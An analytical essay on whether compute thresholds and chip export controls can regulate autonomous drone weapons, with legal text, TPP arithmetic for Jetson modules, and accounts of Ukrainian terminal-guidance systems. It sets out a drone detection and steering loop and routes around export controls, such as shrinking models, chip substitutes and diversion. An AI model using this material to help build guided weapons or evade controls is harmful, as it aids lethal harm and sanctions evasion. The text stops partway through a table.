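# Compute thresholds, cheap onboard processors and the regulation of autonomous weapons

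## What compute rules regulate and what a drone carries

Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the hardware that does it. Governments regulate AI partly through compute thresholds, which are legal triggers based on how powerful a chip is or how much calculation goes into training a model. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips under ECCN 3A090, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the most notable attempt so far to define an AI chip for policy purposes. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that the European Union sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ training operations.

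Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 30 countries had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2020, while the major military powers continued to develop them. The software in these weapons is AI, so one might expect AI rules to apply to it.

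*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data center processors. The training runs that concern regulators use thousands of these at once, whereas a drone carries one small module. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces running models with a few million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules. The paper also explains that regulators focus on data center hardware because they can count chips, license shipments and audit data centers, while an owner's intentions and the use of a finished system are hard to measure.

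### Training, inference and the two kinds of processor

To train an AI model, a computer works through a large set of examples many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are right often enough. In inference, when the model is used, the parameters stay fixed and the model turns a new input, such as a camera frame, into an output, such as a box around a truck. A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference. For a drone, training happens beforehand on a computer on the ground, and only inference happens in the air. A rule could therefore apply to the training computer, the module on board, or both.

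The two phases are measured in different units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total work in a training run is measured in FLOP. TOPS, trillions of operations per second, is a measure of speed that makers of small processors advertise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give 100 TOPS for the Jetson Orin NX, a module common in drones and robots. At that speed, it would perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. Makers usually quote TOPS for operations on short whole numbers, while training mostly uses longer decimal numbers, so comparing a TOPS rating with a FLOP total requires a conversion.

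An embedded processor (a small, low-power computer inside a device) is slower than a data center chip and is also limited by memory, size, weight and electrical power, according to *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A small drone can neither lift the board that holds a data center chip nor power it from its battery, so its designers have to accept a smaller model, a lower-resolution image or a slower response. *SDG-Track* (2025) gives an example from the Jetson Orin Nano, a less powerful processor in the same family as the Orin NX. A modern detector running on it processed fewer than 7 full high-definition images a second. Shrinking the images to 640 by 640 pixels raised the rate to 50, but a distant drone that had covered 12 by 10 pixels then disappeared from the image.

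Sending the video to a bigger computer on the ground would avoid the problem if the radio link held, but in Ukraine it often fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that draws on dozens of interviews, describes jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot. These conditions explain the interest in processing the video on the drone itself.

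### One image through a drone

*Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone built at Drexel University to block an intruding drone as a goalkeeper blocks a ball. The defending drone does every calculation on an onboard Jetson Orin NX.

The drone's processor runs camera frames through an object detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around the things it has learned to recognise, each with a confidence score. If a frame arrives while the processor is busy, the new frame replaces any frame already waiting, so that the drone does not steer by an old picture.

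A detector processes each frame separately, and its boxes flicker or vanish when the image blurs. The next program, a tracker, predicts where the box will appear and matches new boxes to that prediction, including low-confidence ones that a stricter system would discard. Yousuf and colleagues added a filter against sudden jumps, which could otherwise make the drone swerve after a bird or a treetop. The filter discards a box whose centre has moved more than twice the old box's diagonal, unless its confidence score is higher than every score in the last ten frames.

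What remains is a position in the picture, and steering by it takes little arithmetic. Let *c* be the horizontal position of the box's centre as a fraction of the image width. The error is then

*e* = *c* − ½,

which is zero when the target sits in the middle of the frame. The software computes a sideways speed from the size of the error and from how fast the error is changing, caps it at a safe limit, and does the same for the vertical direction. It passes both speeds to the flight controller, the part that keeps any drone stable and drives its motors.

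The image-processing part of this loop ran 48 times a second, and the system had a valid detection in 92.2 percent of frames during real flight. The task was fairly easy, since the goalkeeper moves only sideways and up or down and never has to chase. But the same sequence of sensor, detector, tracker and flight controller appears, with variations, in weapons.

### Three levels of autonomy

"Autonomous" has no settled meaning in this field. Ukraine has no legal definition of it, and CSIS found that soldiers and manufacturers there used it for almost any uncrewed machine with some automatic function. Three abilities therefore need separate names.

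Navigation without satellite signals lets a drone determine its position when jamming has blocked GPS. Typically its computer compares the camera's view with satellite and terrain images that the crew loaded before launch. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation by the Ukrainian technology outlet and the Molfar Intelligence Institute into Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, traces the idea to the scene-matching equipment of American Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1980s. The drone follows its route to a destination that people have chosen. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones follow more than 1,000 waypoints to evade air defences, but on the Lyutyi, one of the best known, a human operator still does most of the steering on the final approach.

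Terminal guidance covers that last stretch. A person finds and confirms the target on the video feed, then software steers the drone. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square closed around a moving truck, and the onboard computer took over. The module costs about $50 to $100, including the camera. Its main attraction is that many jammers protect only the last 200 to 300 metres around a vehicle or a gun, and a drone that has locked on from farther out no longer needs its radio link. Interviewees said it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though some of them worked for companies that sell the equipment. By September 2026 Ukraine was testing it to a common standard. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), a Czech news report,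 describes trials in which drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without the pilot. Six of seven manufacturers passed. The operator still decided whether to activate the automatic mode.

Autonomous target selection removes that confirmation. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The scope of this definition is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon pushing to add AI to weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the directive to the command software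 that assigns targets to many drones at once.

Which side of this line a weapon is on may not be clear from its hardware. Terminal guidance can work with only a tracker that follows a patch of pixels a person has marked, while target selection also needs a detector. Some terminal guidance kits already include a detector. The ZIR module, another Ukrainian product, recognises infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks and locks on from a kilometre away. Whether a person then has to approve the lock depends on the program and the operator's orders, which an inspector could not determine from the processor alone.

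It is also unclear how many weapons are fully autonomous. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that today's weapons have "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. CSIS likewise holds that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but the same paper then calls the V2U "fully autonomous".

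### The capability chain

The processor is one of several things an autonomous weapon depends on. Together they form a chain:

- Data: the labelled images from which a model learns. Yousuf and colleagues took 184,400 pictures of drones from four existing collections and added 3,931 of their own, whereas pictures of camouflaged tanks have to come from somebody's war.
- Training: the computing that turns those images into a model. The Drexel group did it on a desktop machine with a single consumer graphics card.
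- Software: the finished model together with the tracker and the autopilot. Ukrainian companies take much of this from open-source projects, then encrypt their own additions so that a captured drone gives less away.
- Processor: the embedded module that runs the software in flight.
- Sensors: ordinary and thermal cameras above all, which limit what the detector has to work with.
- Airframe: the body, motors, battery and explosive charge. Ukraine alone built about two million drones in 2024, most of them small quadcopters with a pilot's-eye camera.
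- The decision to use force: the orders, laws and habits that settle whether a person must approve each strike.

A rule could apply to any of these links. Compute thresholds apply to two, training and the processor. Blocking one link stops the weapon only if the builder has no workaround, and there are several.

### Three ways a rule can fail

A regulation on data center chips does not restrict the sale of a module far below its performance threshold. Regulators may leave such modules out deliberately. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models with low compute needs and dangerous capabilities among the weak points of compute governance, but they still advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

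A rule can also fail through diversion, in which a distributor lawfully sells an item the rule covers, and the item then reaches a buyer or a use that the rule forbids. In such cases the law is adequate as written, and the weakness is in enforcement.

In the remaining case, the denial succeeds but the buyer finds a substitute. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues judged a Chinese equivalent of the Jetson Orin NX likely in the near future, because Samsung makes that module's chip on a process from 2018 and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already advertising a more advanced one. A builder can also shrink the AI model until it runs on a weaker, unrestricted processor.

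The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Lowering a threshold brings in items that the rule did not cover, but it does nothing about smuggling and may speed up the search for substitutes. The answer also depends on the rule in question. A Jetson module in a Russian drone may fall outside the controls on AI chips but be on a sanctions list for goods bound for Russia. It would then be a gap in the chip controls and a diversion under the sanctions.

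Specialists disagree about whether rules based on compute can effectively regulate autonomous weapons. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance in general, think that specialised military AI probably needs other approaches. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that compute may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI at large, so limits for military systems alone might be workable, but presents this as a hypothesis for research to test.

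Five kinds of evidence bear on the question. Policy arguments explain the purpose of the rules and what their drafters expected them to achieve. Legal texts, with some arithmetic, determine which processors the rules cover. Engineering tests measure how much computation a task takes. Weapons recovered on the battlefield show which parts a manufacturer installed, but not what it would have used if those parts had been unavailable. Trade records show a shipment's recorded destination, but diverted goods often end up elsewhere.

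## The policy arguments for and against relying on compute

An AI system is the product of data, algorithms and compute, and a government that wants to restrict AI has to decide which of these to control. Sastry and colleagues argue for compute, because the other two are information. Once a researcher has published a training method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies remain even if the original is taken down. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, however, is a physical object with limited capacity, and any capacity one person is using is unavailable to others.

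### The case for controlling chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and most buildings that hold such clusters show up in satellite images, though an owner could put one underground. It is excludable because users have to own or rent the chips, and whoever holds them can cut a user off. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and read their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper appeared in 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. A government that controlled these chips could see who is building large models, influence who gets to build them, and stop a training run that breaks the rules.

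In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both require intricate industrial processes to make. They argue that more compute makes a more capable AI, much as more fissile material makes a bigger bomb, and cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Their proposed controls target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states that might use a powerful general-purpose AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

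Even *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares AI chips with uranium, does not propose controlling chips as a way to keep autonomous drones from spreading. It discusses drones in a separate chapter, on military competitiveness, and advises states to secure their own supply of drone parts because many of them depend on Chinese manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues use the same analogy but acknowledge its limits. Chips do not give off radiation that would help inspectors track them across borders, as uranium does. Published model parameters let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training, whereas a published bomb design is not enough to make a bomb. The analogy has a further limit for drones, because a nuclear weapon requires fissile material that has no equivalent here. The Drexel group trained its drone detector on one consumer graphics card, so denying it a data center would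 have made no difference.

The four properties hold less well for the module inside a drone. Satellites can't detect a board that runs off a small battery. An inspector could still count such modules and read their specifications, so they remain quantifiable. A seller can still refuse to supply one, but the same module goes into civilian robots, so the seller would need a way to tell buyers apart. Sastry and colleagues make their claim about concentration for chips from the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing onward. The chip in the Jetson Orin NX is made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, which is one step older, and makers of small processors have more factories to choose from.

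### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticised the two compute thresholds that governments had recently adopted, which were 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order (since revoked) and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. Neither government had explained why it chose its number. No model then in use met the American threshold, although existing models already did harm. Size was also becoming a worse guide to ability. For example, the language model Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker recommended a threshold reset each year at a percentile of the models developers release, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

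Some of this critique is out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, so regulators may soon worry about covering too many. Other parts have grown stronger, though not all of them matter for drones. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model below the threshold can match one above it if its user runs it with far more compute. A drone cannot do this because its board fixes how much compute it has in flight. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, matters more. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A drone builder can fine-tune a public detector on pictures of vehicles.

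Hooker's moving percentile threshold would not catch that builder either, because a detector trained on one graphics card would rank near the bottom by compute in any year. The risk index might catch the builder if it included targeting ability.

Gupta and Reddie apply the critique to weapons. They use "LLM Mirage" to describe the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to its training compute, and that withholding compute therefore prevents misuse. In their account, the belief took hold after researchers found that language models improve predictably with more compute, and officials found that chips fit the existing export licensing system. Compute, a practical bottleneck for frontier research, then became a proxy for the risk of weaponization, although no one had defined weaponization.

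Gupta and Reddie think this makes the rules unstable as well as badly targeted. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that regulated chips and models worldwide by chip performance and training compute. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration authorised exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that because no rule had specified the harm to prevent, nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely. This is a fair criticism of how the government made its decisions, but it doesn't settle whether compute tracks danger, since lobbyists can also overturn a well-targeted rule.

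Their argument about aim rests on two ways around chip restrictions. One is to train efficiently on permitted chips, as Chinese firms did when they trained the language models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on hardware that complied with US export controls. This shows that limiting chip performance does not firmly cap what a laboratory can train. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because both are general-purpose language models that were not built to steer drones. It also does not show how much better the same firms would have done with unrestricted chips, which we would need to know to judge whether the controls had any effect.

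The other route is to build a small system for a single task. Gupta and Reddie cite the small models that Ukrainian forces run on Jetson modules, and Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to pick out the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Zhousidun is evidence of interest more than of capability, but this route leads directly to autonomous weapons, and the scarce input is images of warships. Gupta and Reddie would rather have governments define weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability, and test for it.

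Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that the systems on this second route are likely to stay small because drones and civilian robots face the same limits on weight and power. Delivery robots and loitering munitions therefore use the same kind of chip and run models much smaller than the leading language models. Their example is the V-Bat, a military drone that can operate in swarms. Its American maker, Shield AI, published the specifications of the onboard computer that its autonomy software needs, and they match the Jetson Orin NX. Engineers are also available, since the relevant skills come from self-driving cars and computer vision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that blocking access to the best chips will not stop autonomous weapons from spreading, and they call such restrictions "futile". They expect the quality of military datasets to be a tighter limit than access to chips.

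This conclusion assumes that a modest chip is enough for a useful weapon and that a regulator cannot distinguish the weapon's chip from a delivery robot's. The V-Bat supports the first assumption, but one company's specification does not establish how little computing would be enough, or how well the software works when an enemy tries to fool it. The engineering argument for the second assumption is plausible, but it includes no figures on who buys the modules.

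### What the defenders reply

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, answer Hooker directly. They see a threshold as an initial filter that picks out general-purpose models for a closer look, and they think restrictions should depend on the evaluations that follow. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and they leave those partly to other regulations. They add that most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on training compute.

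*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that if crossing a threshold only obliges a company to register its model, an error means some unnecessary paperwork. Until governments can evaluate AI systems competently, compute and cost may be the only usable proxies they have.

On this account, a threshold that ignores a drone's detector is working as its designers intended. That is a good answer to Hooker, who was writing about rules for general-purpose models. It is a weaker answer to Gupta and Reddie, because their target includes the US export controls on chips. Those controls had a military aim from the start, since the Commerce Department restricted high-end chips in October 2022 to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A defender of the controls has to show that they slow this modernisation, and the argument that training thresholds were only ever a filter does not show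 that.

A different reply concerns what happens as AI gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set it out in a simple model. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* the performance of the resulting AI. Then

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*),

where *f*ₜ combines the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms at time *t*. Both improve, so for any given budget

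*f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*).

The budget needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a fixed budget also rises, including for the largest budgets. Those who spend most on compute therefore tend to reach each new capability first, while everyone else is catching up with the last one.

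The lead held by large developers gives them time to build defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their better models to protect others, for instance by finding flaws in software before people with weaker models can exploit them. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend that society use the compute it can govern to build defences against the small systems that their own proposals do not cover.

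Pilz and colleagues note that a developer's lead shrinks when performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them would gain little. If recognising a truck from 500 metres is a similar task, a drone builder with one graphics card will soon match one with a data center. But the truck's owner can add camouflage and decoys, or send up interceptors. Being slightly better than the opponent may then be worth a great deal, and the larger developer's advantage could last. Testing cheap and expensive models against the same countermeasures would help settle which description fits drones.

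The suggestion about defences also applies imperfectly to drones. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy to a million machines, but a defence against drones usually has to include hardware, such as a jammer or an interceptor, which somebody has to manufacture and bring to the right part of the front. Better AI might improve an interceptor's aim without making up for a shortage of interceptors.

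### Three claims and the evidence for each

The critics' examples are good evidence for one claim, and it is easy to slide from it to two stronger ones:

- Present thresholds miss embedded autonomy.
- No workable threshold could catch it.
- Compute controls therefore have no military value.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that present thresholds miss embedded autonomy, and legal text and some arithmetic are enough to show it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data center chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The EU threshold is more than 50,000 times higher, and the Drexel detector did not need even one A100.

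A different threshold might still catch these weapons. The US executive order that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models in general set one a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on biological sequence data, because someone might use them to design weapons. Whether regulators could also set a separate threshold for targeting depends on what "workable" means. A reasonable reading is that the threshold would have to catch most of the weapons, exclude most other products, and keep doing both for several years.

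Each of these arguments is open to doubt. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a threshold tied to a fixed level of accuracy would have to drop to a sixteenth of its value within three years. Lower thresholds also affect more people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule that included robot modules would cover a far larger market. The argument that mistakes only cause paperwork is much weaker if every robotics laboratory has to do the paperwork.

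Governments could try to regulate by purpose instead, using chips that block forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers this for military drones and calls it speculative. A chip can hardly detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

These are reasons to think that a workable threshold is unlikely. Showing that none exists would require finding the smallest processor on which targeting works well enough to be useful, counting the civilian products that use processors of that size, and measuring how much accuracy falls when a builder switches to a weaker one. If useful targeting needs a module near the top of the embedded range, a threshold might catch much of it. Gupta and Reddie seem to allow for this possibility. They want the Commerce Department to update its thresholds as soon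 as tests show that mid-range chips are enough for a dangerous application, and such updates would be of little use if no threshold could ever work.

A threshold is also only one way to control processors. A sanctions list, such as the one for goods bound for Russia, can include a part regardless of its speed, and it succeeds if the parts stop reaching the sanctioned country.

Anyone who concludes that compute controls have no military value must also assume that steering munitions is the only military use of AI that matters. None of the critics holds that view. Gupta and Reddie say outright that they do not consider compute irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues confine their conclusion to the spread of autonomous weapons, and their paper also describes command software built on large language models. In 2023 the American company Palantir demonstrated such a system, which recommended missiles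 or aircraft to send. This software can stay on the ground, where weight and battery life do not limit it, and large language models run on the scarce chips that export controls cover.

Large computers may also help produce weapons that run on small processors. Distillation, for example, uses a large model to train a small one that keeps much of the large model's ability. A military with plenty of compute could make detectors this way, or train them on simulated battles, and then load them onto a drone's cheap onboard module.

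Finding out whether the controls have military value would require comparing what armed forces did with restricted access to chips to what they would have done without the restriction. Procurement records and evidence on what military data centers are used for might help. Battlefield wreckage is of little use because the data centers are not on the battlefield. Any benefit would have to be weighed against the drawbacks. One, raised by Sastry and colleagues, is that cutting China off from AI chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain that does not depend on the United States.

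Restricting chips could be justified if it delayed an opponent's command software by several years. It would still not stop the same opponent from fitting a $100 guidance module to a quadcopter, so defenders of the controls cannot cite the delay as evidence that the controls also limit cheap autonomous weapons.

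## Where the legal thresholds fall and how far below them embedded processors sit

The detector in a small drone is usually far below the training-compute thresholds in AI safety laws, and the module that runs it is usually far below the chip thresholds in export controls. Modules vary a lot, though, and the most powerful one in Nvidia's Jetson range is now close to the export threshold.

### Training thresholds in late 2026

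The EU has the lowest of the main training thresholds. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

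California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year to keep them applicable to frontier models. As the frontier advances, these updates would probably raise the threshold further above the compute used to train small detectors.

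The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same number and nearly the same definitions, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law will take effect on the same day as New York's. Its thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other states' laws.

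All three states use the number from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Some arithmetic shows how far a drone builder is from any of these lines. Suppose a graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second without a break, which is generous for the kind of consumer card on which the Drexel group trained its detector. It would reach the EU threshold after

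10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3,200 years. California's threshold would take 32,000 years.

A builder could get a more capable model out of one card by distilling somebody else's large model into a small one. The Commission's guidelines partly cover this. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer who distils or compresses a model that took more than 10²³ operations to train must count the operations used to train the original. A small derivative of a large general-purpose model can therefore still count as general-purpose. This closes one way around the threshold for chatbots, but it doesn't bring weapons under the Act, which excludes them on other grounds.

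### Exclusions that apply at any number

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. According to Recital 24, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the drafters excluded these systems because defence policy has its own place in the EU treaties and because they considered public international law a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

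Under the same recital, the Act covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes, and a military system that a police force later adopts. It does not cover an army's use of a civilian product that the army has adapted. This last case is the usual one for drones, since a brigade can download a public detector, fine-tune it on pictures of tanks and load it onto a module. If the Commission cut its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10¹⁵, the Act would apply to many more developers but still not to that brigade. The AI Act is therefore a poor example of a compute threshold that fails to catch autonomous weapons, because its drafters never meant it to cover them.

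The American state laws have no general military exclusion, but they narrowly define the models they cover. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and a program that only detects vehicles in images meets neither condition.

The mismatch is odd because the harms in these laws include something very like an autonomous attack. In the California and New York texts, a "catastrophic risk" can be an incident in which a model kills or seriously injures more than fifty people by acting with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that would be murder if a human did it. A swarm of drones that selected its own targets could fit that description. But the laws cover only frontier models, and they exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. A large language model that assigned targets from a command post might count as a frontier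 model, but the laws would still exclude its lawful use by the US military.

### How the export rules measure a chip

US export controls, which do have a military aim, measure a chip's speed. The entry that matters is ECCN 3A090. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

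MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Chip makers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. 2 × MacTOPS is therefore normally the TOPS figure the maker advertises, and TPP is that figure times the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers.

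Multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's legal status by quoting its speed at a different precision. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product usually stays the same. If it differs between precisions, the highest value counts. The calculation adds up all the processing units on one chip but not across the chips in a machine, so two modules on the same drone would each have their own TPP.

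The rule also requires the "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping multiplications by zero. If a developer sets two of every four parameters in a model to zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip those multiplications and finish the calculation in about half the time. In its brochures, Nvidia often counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. This "sparse" figure is double the dense one, and most advertised ratings for Jetson modules are sparse.

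The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without this measure, a company could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and let the buyer connect them.

3A090 has two tiers for processors:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
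| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Note 2 then removes a large group of products. Neither tier applies to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. For a robot or drone module, only the first line of the table matters. A further note carries the exemption over to the entries for devices that contain such chips, so a module with an exempt chip does not become subject to these controls as a finished product. (A different presumption applies to factories that make advanced chips for other companies.)

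The current text requires a licence to send an upper-tier chip anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department does not enforce all of this. The worldwide requirement dates from the framework of January 2025, according to guidance of 31 May from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements. An older requirement, from November 2023, remains fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. That requirement applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country on the same list, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere.

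### The arithmetic for drone modules

Nvidia advertises 100 sparse TOPS at 8 bits for the Jetson Orin NX, the module that the Drexel group used and that matches the specification of the V-Bat's computer. Its TPP is

(100 ÷ 2) × 8 = 400,

or one twelfth of 4,800. The same calculation for other Nvidia products gives the following:

| Processor | Advertised sparse rating | Dense rate (trillions a second) | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
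| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 40 at 8 bits | 20 | 160 | 3% |
| Jetson Orin NX | 100 at 8 bits | 50 | 400 | 8% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 at 8 bits | 137.5 | 1,100 | 23% |
| Jetson Thor | 2,070 at 4 bits | 1,035 | 4,140 | 86% |
| H200 (data center) | 3,958 at 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% |

By this measure an H200 is about 14 times as powerful as the largest Orin module, the AGX Orin, but 40 times as powerful as the Orin NX and nearly 100 times as powerful as the Orin Nano. A comparison of data center chips with "a Jetson" therefore needs to specify which Jetson.

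The three Orin modules fall below even the 1,600 threshold, so they would stay outside 3A090 even if Note 2 did not exist and Nvidia sold them for data centers.

Jetson Thor, which Nvidia released in 2025 for humanoid robots and other large machines, is different. To avoid the density lines without Note 2, a chip with a TPP of 4,140 would need a density below 1.6, and therefore an area of more than

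4,140 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2,590 square millimetres.

That is over three times the area of Nvidia's H100, which is already close to the largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print. So Thor would fall into one tier or the other whatever its exact size, and it is exempt only because Nvidia sells it for robots. A drone builder can ignore the intended market, but Thor is an unlikely choice for a cheap quadcopter because the module costs about $3,000 in bulk and can draw up to 130 watts.

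A 16 percent increase would bring Thor's TPP to 4,800, so a successor could easily reach the threshold. Its export would still not be banned, because the eCFR lists two licence exceptions for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not meant for data centers. One lets a company export to countries such as China after notifying the government in advance.

Ratings can also change after the sale. In January 2025 Nvidia released free software that let the Orin NX draw more power and run faster, and raised its advertised rating from 100 to 157 TOPS, which corresponds to a TPP of 628. If a regulator had set a threshold of 500 to keep the Orin NX below it, the update would have put the Orin NX above the threshold, including units already sold.

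### How the upper end moved in 2026

A change to the chip rules in January 2026 concerned much more powerful hardware than small drones carry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export chips from the United States to China, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

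The exporter still needs a licence, and the conditions are strict. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, the buyer has to screen its remote users, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. But officials now start to presume a refusal at more than four times the level at which the control begins.

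### What a lower threshold would also cover

The government could lower the threshold enough to cover the Orin NX, but ordinary consumer products have processors of similar power. The estimates below use manufacturers' published ratings and assume 8-bit operations. They are approximate because manufacturers do not always specify the precision or whether a figure assumes sparsity.

| Product | Rating in TOPS | Approximate TPP |
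| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 40 (sparse) | 160 |
| iPhone 15 Pro, neural engine only | 35 | 280 |
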